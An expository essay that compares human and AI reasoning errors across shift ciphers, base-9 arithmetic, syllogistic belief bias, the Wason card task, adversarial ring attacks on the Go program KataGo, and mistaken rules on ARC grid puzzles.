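Habits from training can affect a model's answer even when a problem contains no distracting detail. Language models tend to do better when the right answer is likely text and when the task is common. This looks very nonhuman on a puzzle such as a cipher, because the puzzle's rules determine the answer, however likely or unlikely it sounds. But people show a related tendency in logic, where they often accept bad arguments for conclusions they already believe.

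### Ciphers that depend on familiarity

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predicted the effect by asking what problem a model is trained to solve. Models are trained mostly to predict the next word of internet text, so they expected to find traces of this training even in tasks that don't involve prediction. They compare these traces to human back pain, which biologists partly attribute to a body plan that evolved for walking on four legs.

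One of their tasks was the shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Stay here" becomes "Fgnl urer". To decode it, number the letters from 1 to 26, subtract 13, and add 26 if the result is below 1:

| Cipher letter | F | g | n | l | u | r | e | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 14 | 12 | 21 | 18 | 5 | 18 |
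| After the shift | 19 | 20 | 1 | 25 | 8 | 5 | 18 | 5 |
| Message | S | t | a | y | h | e | r | e |

Decoding a shift of 12 takes the same steps as decoding a shift of 13, so anyone who can read "Fgnl urer" this way can also read "Efmk tqdq". GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. Those three are the most common online. A shift of 1 is the simplest illustration of the idea, Julius Caesar used a shift of 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests a more general method, but it was also unusually accurate at 13.

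GPT-4 was also better at decoding likely sentences than unlikely ones. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of likely sentences, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?", but only 13% of unlikely ones, such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(answer given input) ∝ P(input given answer) × P(answer)

For a cipher, the first term on the right should be zero for every answer but the correct one, so the second term shouldn't matter. But a network's estimates are never that exact. In one test, GPT-4 decoded "chanted" as "changed" in a sentence saying that names were chanted for security reasons. The two words differ by one letter, both in English and in the cipher. Suppose the model gives the coded word a probability of 0.9 if the answer is "chanted" and 0.05 if it is "changed", but "changed" is 100 times more likely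 in that sentence. The products for "chanted" and "changed" are then in the ratio 0.9 to 5, so the model writes "changed".

When GPT-4 couldn't decode a shift cipher, it sometimes produced a famous quotation. It decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities as "To be or not to be". This also fits the formula, because when the input gives the model almost no information, the output depends almost entirely on how likely each answer is. The same effect appears in other tasks. GPT-4 reversed the order of a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53% when it was an unlikely one. Models often counted the words in a list more accurately when the total was a multiple of ten, since round numbers are more common in text.

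McCoy and colleagues assume that a person who can decode one shift knows the method and can decode the others. This is plausible, although a regular visitor to puzzle forums might know the letter pairs for a shift of 13 by heart and need much longer for 12. A careless proofreader might also read "chanted" as "changed". A human counterpart to the near-total failure at a shift of 12 is much harder to find among people who know the method and have time.

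### What written reasoning changes

A model can apply the general method by writing out the steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, a 2024 paper that tested all 25 shifts, reports that prompting a model to do this improves accuracy considerably but leaves it far from perfect.

In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests with the reasoning model o1-preview. It did much better than GPT-4 overall but was still sensitive to the answer's likelihood, decoding 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely.

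On the original tests, o1-preview did about equally well on common and rare versions of a task. The difference returned when the tests became harder. For example, o1-preview was better at sorting words into alphabetical order than into reverse alphabetical order when all the words began with "i". It also decoded messages with a letter shift of 13 better than those with a shift of 12 when the messages were not very likely.

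o1-preview formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100% accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9% accuracy, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. Accuracy alone could hide this difference, though the token counts don't show which part of the process caused the difficulty. McCoy and colleagues suggest that likely text may have an advantage both when the model writes each step and when it chooses between possible lines of reasoning.

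These results are from 2024. Invent with Python (2026) reported an informal test from April 2026 in which chat models from OpenAI and DeepSeek read a message encoded with a shift of 13. That is weak evidence of progress, because 13 is the most common shift and the message was an ordinary request.

### Addition in base 9

A change of rules can have the same effect as a rare cipher. In *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), Wu, Qiu and colleagues gave models familiar tasks with one convention changed. One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the second column counts nines instead of tens. For 27 + 35, the right column adds up to twelve, which is one nine and three ones, so we write 3 and carry 1. The left column is then 2 + 3 + 1, or 6, and the answer is 63. Someone who forgot the new rule would write 62.

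The table gives GPT-4's accuracy. To check whether GPT-4 understood the rule, the researchers also asked it for the next number in each base.

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, plain question | 82.3% | 23.4% | 100% | 38.4% | 63.0% |
| Addition, step by step | 60.2% | 38.6% | 98.2% | 56.5% | 74.0% |
| The same, after 16 worked examples | 99.9% | 88.4% | 99.9% | 86.9% | 88.7% |
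| Next number | 98.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 91.0% | 100% |

GPT-4 usually gave the correct next number in base 9, so it must have understood the instruction most of the time. Without worked examples, it did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11, even though 9 and 11 are closer to 10. Wu and colleagues attribute this to how common bases 8 and 16 are. They found similar drops in accuracy on other tasks. When they swapped the starting positions of the knights and bishops in chess, GPT-4's accuracy at judging whether an opening was legal fell from 87.8% to 53.6% (guessing would give 50%).

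Wu and colleagues conclude that the models rely partly on procedures that work only under the usual conditions. Sixteen worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 38.6% to 88.4%, which complicates this conclusion. If GPT-4 already had the general method, its low score came largely from failing to apply it. But the examples might also have taught it to do something it couldn't do before.

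The researchers suspect that people would also do worse in base 9 under time pressure, but not necessarily if they had time to think and revise. They didn't test this. Most adults have added in base 10 since childhood, so a fair comparison would also need to give them some practice in base 9.

This test used a version of GPT-4 from March 2023. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) includes addition in the same bases in a wider set of tests, so researchers were still using the task two years later. The results for o1-preview suggest that reasoning models should have much less trouble with short sums in base 9, but that the gap could return with harder problems, as it did with sorting.

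### Believing the conclusion

All students read, and some people who read are professors. It doesn't follow that some students are professors, because it's possible that none of those professors are students. Most people find this easier to notice than the same flaw in an argument whose conclusion is true, such as "All students read, and some people who read write essays, so some students write essays."

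Psychologists call this belief bias. In a 1983 study by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions about 90% of the time. In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues looked for the same bias in five models, including GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2. They wrote new problems so that the models couldn't have memorized the answers, and later gave the same problems to people.

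People and all five models judged arguments more accurately when valid arguments had believable conclusions and invalid ones had unbelievable conclusions. In both people and models, the stronger part of this bias was a tendency to call an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. When the conclusion was unbelievable, the judgments of people and most of the models depended more on whether it followed from the premises. Problems that were harder for people also tended to be harder for the models, even among problems of the same type.

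The bias was slight on easier questions. When people and models were told to suppose that puddles are bigger than seas, they nearly always inferred that seas are smaller than puddles. So they could set aside what they knew about the world when the inference was simple enough.

Belief bias may resemble the cipher errors. A believable conclusion is usually also a likely piece of text, and a reasoner who is unsure whether an argument is valid could use that likelihood to decide. The Bayesian account of "chanted" and "changed" would then apply to syllogisms too. But people are often unsure about validity, while a person who has worked through a cipher letter by letter has little doubt about the answer.

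### Four cards

The Wason selection task, which the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in the 1960s, tests how people check a rule. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the sides facing up show D, F, 3 and 7. The rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. People are asked which cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

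The answer is D and 7. A D without a 3 behind it would break the rule, and so would a 7 with a D behind it. The 3 can't break the rule, whatever is on its other side, but most people choose it over the 7. Many more people choose correctly when the rule is about everyday life. For example, if the rule is that people who drink alcohol must be 21 or older, and the cards show "beer", "soda", "25" and "16", the correct choices are "beer" and "16".

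Lampinen and colleagues asked people and models to choose exactly two cards, so guessing would succeed one time in six. Overall, people didn't do significantly better than chance. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, did better than chance with realistic rules but not with arbitrary ones. The models were generally more accurate than people. They too did better with realistic rules, although the advantage was only marginally significant for two of the five models.

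People and models both did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, but they tended to make different errors. People often chose the two cards named in the rule, such as D and 3, or both letters or both numbers. Models made these mistakes less often, but they were more likely to choose a card like F, which can't break the rule. The comparison of errors isn't very secure, because the models' errors depended partly on how the researchers scored the answers, and people could change their selection before submitting it.

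### Coffee, stew and a stove

The models in that study date from 2022 and 2023, but newer models show similar effects in everyday situations. In one scene from Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. About 79% of people correctly answered that the coffee gets colder. When the scene had stew instead of coffee, fewer than 1% said it gets colder.

The answer about the stew may not be an error in reasoning. Someone who turns on a stove when there is stew on the table probably intends to heat it, and the question asks only which outcome is more likely. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that their questions contain some ambiguity. Other examples are clearer. If Chicago or a painting is north of Ali and Ali turns around, it is still north of Ali. People answered 64% of questions about distant landmarks and compass directions correctly, but only 58% of those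 about nearby objects.

Gemma 4 12B, the model that matched the human pattern best, was right 61% of the time, compared with 71% for people. Its accuracy had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy when results were averaged within each of 22 combinations of topic and question format. The correlation was 0.40 on scenes that differed only in an irrelevant word, such as "coffee" or "stew". The model's accuracy was therefore a much better guide to which kinds of question people find hard than to the effect of a particular word.

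To find out what made the model's answers humanlike, Studdiford and Lupyan examined its attention heads, the many small units that carry information from one token to another. They used this procedure:

1. Run the model on a sentence such as "The painting is North of Ali."
2. Run it again with "mountain" instead of "painting", which shouldn't affect the answer, and with "South" instead of "North", which should.
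3. Copy the activity of one head from an altered run into the original run and measure how far the model's preference between the two answers moves.
4. Classify the head as content-sensitive if the change of object has more effect, and as abstraction-sensitive if the change of relation does.

They then switched off growing numbers of each kind of head. Switching off content-sensitive heads quickly made the models' answers less like people's. Switching off abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect on the resemblance than switching off heads at random. The results were similar across the 15 models in this part of the study.

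Switching off the content-sensitive heads provides causal evidence that the models' humanlike answers depend on them, but some of the effect may be general damage. It also reduced accuracy more than switching off random heads did, and the content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, which supply information to later ones. The researchers matched the number of random heads they switched off, but not their positions in the network.

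### Fewer errors, or more human ones

DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 resembled people less on these questions because they avoided mistakes that people often made. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) seems to show the opposite pattern, since it found that known human fallacies make up a larger share of the errors of stronger models.

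The researchers used a theory of reasoning developed by one of them, the philosopher Philipp Koralus. According to the theory, people keep several possible answers in mind and sometimes drop one too early when new information arrives. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Suppose also that Sally has a king. In earlier research, about 60% of people concluded that Mary has an ace. But Sally could have a king even if the statement about John is the true one.

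Richardson and colleagues used software based on the theory to generate 383 problems that should lead people into a fallacy, and gave them to 38 models. They ranked the models by their scores on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. For each model they calculated:

fallacy rate = wrong answers that match the predicted fallacy / all wrong answers

Models with higher scores tended to have higher fallacy rates (rank correlation 0.36). Overall accuracy averaged 40.6% and had almost no correlation with the scores. Reversing the order of the statements turned many of the fallacies into correct answers, and the change was significant in most models. People are also sensitive to the order of statements in such problems.

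A model can become less humanlike overall while its remaining errors become more humanlike. These invented results for 100 problems show how:

| | Right answers | Human fallacies | Other errors | Fallacy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40 | 20 | 40 | 33% |
| Stronger model | 80 | 12 | 8 | 60% |

The stronger model commits fewer human fallacies than the weaker one, but its other errors have fallen by a larger proportion, so fallacies make up more of its remaining errors. If people commit the fallacy on 40 of the problems, the stronger model is further from the human count, even though a larger share of its errors are human fallacies.

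This explains how both trends could be true, but it doesn't fully describe the data. In the study of fallacies, stronger models weren't more accurate. If accuracy stays level while fallacies make up more of the errors, the number of fallacies should rise, yet Richardson and colleagues found no significant evidence that it did. Their trend is probably weak. They also chose only problems on which the theory predicts a fallacy, and compared the models with the theory's predictions instead of testing people on the same problems. The strongest models they tested were from early 2025, such as GPT-4.5, so the trend may not continue in the much more capable models released since.

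### From shared errors to shared mechanisms

Because the errors are similar, Studdiford and Lupyan infer that people also rely heavily on pattern matching, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it appears.

As with visual illusions, belief bias in a model is little evidence that it shares a mechanism with people, because a model that works very differently could reproduce the errors by learning what people tend to write. Lampinen and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suggest that people and models may each acquire the bias because it is useful. Most conclusions that people meet in ordinary life are both believable and true, so relying on belief usually gives the right answer, and two different systems could learn to do so independently.

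More data on human errors wouldn't necessarily settle the matter. In the retest, a wrong first answer multiplied the odds of a wrong second answer by 3.84, but a person with an abstract understanding of the situation might also misread the same scene twice. Studdiford and Lupyan note that people who make such an error can recognize it on reflection. They don't claim that people lack abstract models of the world.

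Similarities in the finer details of errors are more informative, because a different mechanism is less likely to reproduce them by accident. Models tended to be less confident about the syllogisms that people took longer to answer, even after Lampinen and colleagues controlled for the type of problem and whether the answer was right. This favors some similarity in processing, although a problem could be hard for two systems for different reasons. People and models made different errors on the card task, which counts against a close match. The brain also seems to rely on regions outside its language areas to override a habitual answer, while a language model has to do everything in one network. People and models could therefore share a bias but overcome it in different ways.

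Researchers could test where the models' belief bias comes from by training one model on ordinary text and another on text without people's faulty arguments. If both models had the same bias, they couldn't have learned it by copying those arguments. Nobody could run the same experiment on people, because it would mean controlling everything they hear and read from birth.

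## A weakness in superhuman Go programs

A system that is far better than people at a task can still make mistakes that a beginner would avoid. The best programs for the board game Go have beaten top professionals for years. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to play against KataGo, one of the strongest. The new program won nearly every game, even though novices can beat it.

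### Stones, groups and liberties

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19. Stones of the same color connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A single stone in the middle of an empty board has four liberties, and two stones side by side have six. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, the whole group comes off the board. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins, so losing one large group can decide a game.

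Counting a group's liberties doesn't always show whether the group is safe. It may have few liberties but be able to capture the stones around it, or have many and already have no way to escape.

KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate its chance of winning. It learned by playing tens of millions of games against itself. It also searches ahead by trying sequences of moves and using the network to evaluate the results. Researchers measure search in visits, which are roughly the positions the program examines before each move. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

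### How a weak player wins

The attacking program trained by playing about a million games against fixed copies of KataGo. It could use KataGo's network to predict replies, but it had no access to the weights and could make only legal moves. Its training took about 14% as much computation as KataGo's.

An earlier attacker had exploited something close to a technicality. When KataGo played without search, the attacker got it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. The researchers blocked this by stopping KataGo from passing early, then trained a new attacker. The new one found a more serious weakness, which also worked against KataGo without the block:

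| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

The attacker's method has four steps:

1. It places a small group of stones that looks certain to die.
2. KataGo surrounds this group with stones that join up into a ring.
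3. The attacker surrounds the ring from the outside.
4. The attacker fills the ring's last liberties and captures it before KataGo captures the small group inside.

In one game, the attacker began to surround a ring of KataGo's stones at move 74, and KataGo could have saved them at any time until move 189. In games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

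A Go novice on the research team beat the attacker twice, by 36.5 and 65.5 points. The attacker also ranked as a novice on a public server, where it played more than 2,300 games. It was still predicting moves as if its opponents were KataGo, but the researchers doubted that better predictions would have helped it much. The attacker therefore beats KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness, not by playing Go well.

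People can use the same method. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team, learned it by studying the attacker's games. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes him as a strong amateur. Without help from a computer, he won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program run by someone else. He also won after giving the program nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. He beat both KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits. The attack is a strategy that a person can understand and adapt during a game, whereas adversarial images usually depend on precise changes that a computer has to calculate.

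### Why rings might be hard to judge

David Wu, who created KataGo, has suggested that its neural network counts a ring's liberties more than once. The network is convolutional, so each layer mainly combines information from neighboring points, and information about a long group has to pass along it through many layers. If the network adds up liberties along the way, the total for an ordinary chain of stones stops growing at the end of the chain. A ring has no end, so the network could keep adding the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties might then look as safe as a group with ten or fifteen.

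The best evidence that the ring shape matters comes from matched controls. Wang and colleagues took positions that contained a ring and changed one or two stones to open it. This hardly affected the score and didn't change the liberties, the safety of any group or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the original and altered positions very differently.

The researchers also compared the network's internal activity on these pairs. In the 26th layer, two or three of the 256 channels (sets of units that cover the whole board) responded very differently to closed and open rings. The same channels changed noticeably after KataGo trained on ring positions. They showed no unusual response when the researchers changed a stone in a ring that was already open.

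These results show that closing a ring changes KataGo's judgment, but not that the network counts the same liberties repeatedly. Ordinary code already gives the network liberty counts as input, so if Wu is right, the network must make a separate estimate that outweighs them. The researchers also didn't alter the channels to see whether KataGo's judgment changed, and they acknowledge that the problem may start in an earlier layer.

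More search corrects some of the errors. In ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move with 1,600 visits, 500,000 visits led it to choose a winning move in eight. But attackers that train against deeper search learn to set longer traps. In games against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 in games with less search. The researchers also tested KataGo with a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost with a million, and it chose a losing move in all five.

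### Three attempts to remove the weakness

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses. The first, which Wu had already introduced, was to train KataGo on examples of the attack. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's training games started from positions with a ring in danger, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker soon lost nearly all its games. But after more training, the attacker won 47% of games against the May 2023 version of KataGo at 4,096 visits.

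The same thing happened with later versions. One new attacker beat the December 2023 version with rings. Another won 91% of its games at 512 visits with a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and can't take one back because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. KataGo's developers added examples of both attacks to its training. By May 2024, these attackers' win rates had fallen to 3% and zero, but Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which won with larger rings.

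The second defense alternated between training KataGo against the latest attacker and training the attacker against the new KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the earlier attackers but still lost most of its games to the last one at 4,096 visits. A separate attacker, which had never played the intermediate versions, was trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defender. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, so the defense offered some protection. However, the defense seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the final version lost 66% of its games to the KataGo of 2022.

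The attackers in all nine rounds used rings, though the rings varied in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences hardly matter to a person defending against the attack, but KataGo didn't reliably apply what it had learned about one kind of ring to other kinds.

For the third defense, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional part of KataGo with a vision transformer and trained the new program from scratch through self-play. If rings are hard to judge because convolutional layers work locally, a transformer might do better because it can relate distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues estimated that the new program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, and it won two of three games against professionals. But it lost 78% of games to a retrained ring attacker, even with twice as many visits. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games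 to the original attacker, which had trained only against KataGo.

| Defender | Ring attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | not reported | 78% |

The attacker in the May 2024 row also did better than its predecessor against the December version with deep search, winning 35% of games instead of 27%. The May figures therefore don't mean that the extra training made KataGo worse.

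The third result shows that the weakness doesn't depend on a convolutional network, although a much deeper transformer might still avoid it. Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely remaining cause. Rings are rare in normal games, and if both copies of a program wrongly consider a ring safe, neither is likely to attack it, so the program gets few chances to learn that it was wrong. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly. One test would be to train a program against varied opponents, as some systems for other games have done.

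Tseng and colleagues didn't test the larger networks that KataGo's developers began releasing in May 2024, so their results don't show whether the Go programs of 2026 still have the weakness.

### Chess players who miss a faster win

Human experts also overlook moves they are able to find. In *Why good thoughts block better ones*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) studied the Einstellung effect, in which the first idea that comes to mind keeps a person from finding a better one. Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes an experiment in which players had to reach checkmate as quickly as possible. The position allowed both a well-known sequence called the smothered mate and a faster, less familiar one. Players who noticed the smothered mate seemed unable to see the faster solution. When the experimenters moved one bishop so that the smothered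 mate no longer worked, the players found the faster solution.

The players' eye movements help explain this. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports that the first idea directs attention toward information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, even when players believe they are looking for alternatives.

In both cases, a small change to the board shows that the player can handle a very similar position. But a familiar pattern distracts the chess players from a better move, while KataGo misjudges a pattern it rarely encounters. The chess players also still had a winning sequence despite their mistake, whereas KataGo lost the game.

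Another difference is how easily the player can correct the mistake. A chess player who has seen the faster mate would probably look for it next time, although these experiments didn't test that. Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to tell novice Go players how to defend against the ring attack, and they expect amateurs to succeed almost every time, though they didn't measure this. KataGo, by contrast, still lost to new kinds of ring after training on many examples.

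### Superhuman play without the right concept

Tseng and colleagues conclude that even the best Go programs fail to represent a feature of the game that amateurs learn easily. Because rings are rare, KataGo could win nearly all its ordinary games with either a sound general method for judging groups or a shortcut that fails on rings. Its losses in games with rings are therefore better evidence about its method than its many wins. Its failures after training on rings are even stronger evidence that it lacks a general concept, because a program that had learned one should have handled rings of other sizes.

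The objection is that any player might have such a weakness if an opponent could practice against a frozen copy of them. No Go player is perfect, and KataGo couldn't learn from its losses while the attacker was training. If someone could play a million games against a human champion who forgot each one, they would probably find a trick that worked repeatedly. A real champion would notice after a few defeats and change strategy. On this view, the result reflects the unequal conditions as much as it reflects KataGo.

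This explains why an attacker can find some way to win, but not why the winning method relies on a mistake that novices can avoid. A trick that worked on a frozen human champion might depend on positions that every other human also finds difficult. The weakness also extends beyond the copies the attacker practiced against. Without further training, the original attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs that even the best human players almost never beat.

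Retraining gave KataGo some of the feedback that, according to the objection, it had lacked, but the attackers could then train against the retrained version, which was no longer learning. Tseng and colleagues suggest a defense in which the defender keeps learning while the attacker does, which would make the conditions more equal. If the defender had lost to rings many times and still lost to new kinds, a lack of feedback could no longer explain the weakness.

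## Human and machine mistakes on the same grid puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a collection of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, allows a closer comparison of human and machine mistakes than the Go games do. People and language models have attempted the same puzzles, and both had to construct a whole answer rather than choose one from a list.

### How an ARC puzzle works

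An ARC puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of colored grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, filling in the answer cell by cell.

In one puzzle, the answer is a square made of four copies of the input. The top-left copy is unchanged, and each of the others, going clockwise, has a further quarter turn. Suppose the input has red and blue cells (R and B) in its top row and green and yellow ones (G and Y) below them:

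| | Correct answer | Copies without turns | Reflections instead of turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | R B G R | R B R B | R B B R |
| Row 2 | G Y Y B | G Y G Y | G Y Y G |
| Row 3 | B Y Y G | R B R B | G Y Y G |
| Row 4 | R G B R | G Y G Y | R B B R |

Both wrong answers match frequent human mistakes on the real puzzle. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) analyzed these mistakes, along with thousands of others, in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*. Someone who makes the first mistake has noticed the four copies but not the turns. A wrong choice on a multiple-choice test rarely shows this much about the rule the solver had in mind.

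### High scores and the test set-up

The strongest models now make few mistakes on the original ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and in 2026 the best scores on the harder ARC-AGI-2 passed 90%. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced the newest version, which consists of small games without instructions. The player must discover the rules and the goal by exploring.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two harnesses. With the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations.

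| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with no reasoning effort and the Provider Adapter than with maximum effort and the Standard harness, so most of its failures with the Standard harness don't show that the games were beyond its ability. ARC Prize, which runs the test, keeps the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface. But people remember what they tried a few moves ago, so in this respect the Provider Adapter is closer to the conditions for human players.

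Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, scored 7.8% in a set-up that discarded its reasoning after each action, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this score with Astra's 99.9%, although the harnesses were different. In November 2026, TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* reported that a newer version of Astra scored 100%, but did not name the harness.

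The claim that people can solve every puzzle doesn't mean that a typical person can. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that between two and ten people attempted each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and at least two of them solved it. Two people who tried a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles scored 97% and 98%, but across 400 of the public puzzles, online participants averaged about 60% with one attempt per puzzle. Those participants made many mistakes that can be compared with those of models.

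### Turning a wrong answer into a program

Early comparisons relied on researchers' judgments of what had gone wrong. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) found that many human errors were careless slips, signs of giving up, or near misses by people who had clearly grasped the idea. The errors of GPT-4 and of programs built for ARC were harder to categorize.

LeGris and colleagues looked instead for a rule that would produce each wrong answer. They expressed rules as short programs in a language designed for ARC, with 160 basic operations such as rotating a grid or recoloring an object. Their procedure has four steps:

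1. Start with a program that solves the puzzle correctly.
2. Give a language model the puzzle, the program and one wrong answer, and ask it to rewrite a few lines so that the program produces that answer.
3. Make the changes and delete any lines that no longer affect the result.
4. Run the new program on the test grid, and keep it only if it reproduces the wrong answer.

A correct program for the puzzle with the four copies could have six lines. Three turn the input by different amounts, two place copies side by side, and the last stacks the two halves. To make the copies without turning them, the language model could change one line to place the input beside itself and the last line to stack two copies of that pair. The other four lines would then have no effect, leaving a two-line program. The program that LeGris and colleagues obtained for this mistake was also four lines shorter than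 the correct one.

The language model, a version of Google's Gemini, made 15 attempts at each wrong answer and could rewrite up to eight lines. Running the program checks its guesses, although the researchers allowed up to two mismatched cells in all but the smallest grids.

The human answers came from *H-ARC* (2024), a collection of attempts by more than 1,700 people at 800 puzzles. LeGris and colleagues removed blank grids, copies of grids on the screen and answers that were probably slips of the mouse, which left 6,261 distinct errors. They then gave 400 of the puzzles ten times each to Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B, two reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. They ran GPT-OSS-120B at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Including Qwen3.5-27B, the four configurations produced 4,166 distinct errors.

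The procedure reproduced 49% of the wrong human attempts and 52% to 63% of the wrong machine attempts, depending on the configuration. Some of the rest may come from rules more complicated than the correct one, and others may not follow any consistent rule. The procedure tends to miss the more complicated rules because it can replace lines but not add them.

A program that reproduces an answer exactly doesn't show how the solver arrived at the rule, and different programs often produce the same grid. When LeGris and colleagues tested the procedure on errors they had created themselves, it recovered the exact program only about two-thirds of the time.

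### What the mistaken rules have in common

The programs for human errors tended to be shorter than the correct programs, by an average of 19.1% on the 400 puzzles that the models also attempted. Some of this comes from the procedure, which can delete lines but can't add them. LeGris and colleagues therefore ran it on correct answers too, and those programs were 5.2% shorter. They attribute the remaining 13.9 percentage points to people's use of simpler rules. All four model configurations showed the same tendency.

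That estimate may be too high. A program that has to give a wrong answer can skip a necessary step, so wrong answers from any source might lead to shorter programs than correct answers do. A stricter control would use wrong answers produced by rules of the same length as the correct rule.

Some mistaken rules fit only some of a puzzle's examples. In one puzzle, every shape should become blue except the odd one out, which should become red. The most common wrong answer fits a program that colors the rightmost shape red, which works in the first two examples but not in the third. About 21% of the human errors that the procedure reproduced fit a rule of this kind.

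These partial rules were more likely to fit the first examples than the last ones (36% against 16%). LeGris and colleagues suggest that people may go through the examples in order when forming or checking a rule, and stop too early. They connect this with Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, or settling for something good enough. But they acknowledge that puzzle designers may put simpler examples first. A rule that overlooks a later complication would then fit the early examples regardless of how people checked it.

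Another 2% of the reproduced human errors fit a rule that works for every example but gives a different answer on the test grid. Such a rule is arguably as good as the intended one. For the remaining 77%, the rule fits none of the examples. This is a problem for the idea that people settle for a partial explanation, because checking the rule against even one example should have led them to reject it. These people may have had a better rule in mind and applied it badly, or the program that reproduces their error may not be the rule they used.

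The most common error in both people and models was choosing the wrong feature, such as position instead of rarity in the odd-shape puzzle. It accounted for 45% of the reproduced human errors and 43% to 64% of the reproduced model errors. Gemini also assigned these categories, and this one is broad enough to include any correct operation with a wrong color or other value. The full procedure recovered the intended category at most 76% of the time on errors that LeGris and colleagues had created themselves.

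### The effect of reasoning effort

The machine errors changed greatly with reasoning effort. In the table, "extra shortening" is the difference, in percentage points, from programs for correct answers. The last three columns cover only errors that the procedure reproduced.

| | Accuracy | Extra shortening | Rule fits some examples | No clear category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 | 14.7% | 33.4% |
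| GPT-OSS-120B, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 | 33.0% | 9.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 | 33.6% | 9.6% |
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 | 22.1% | 22.3% |

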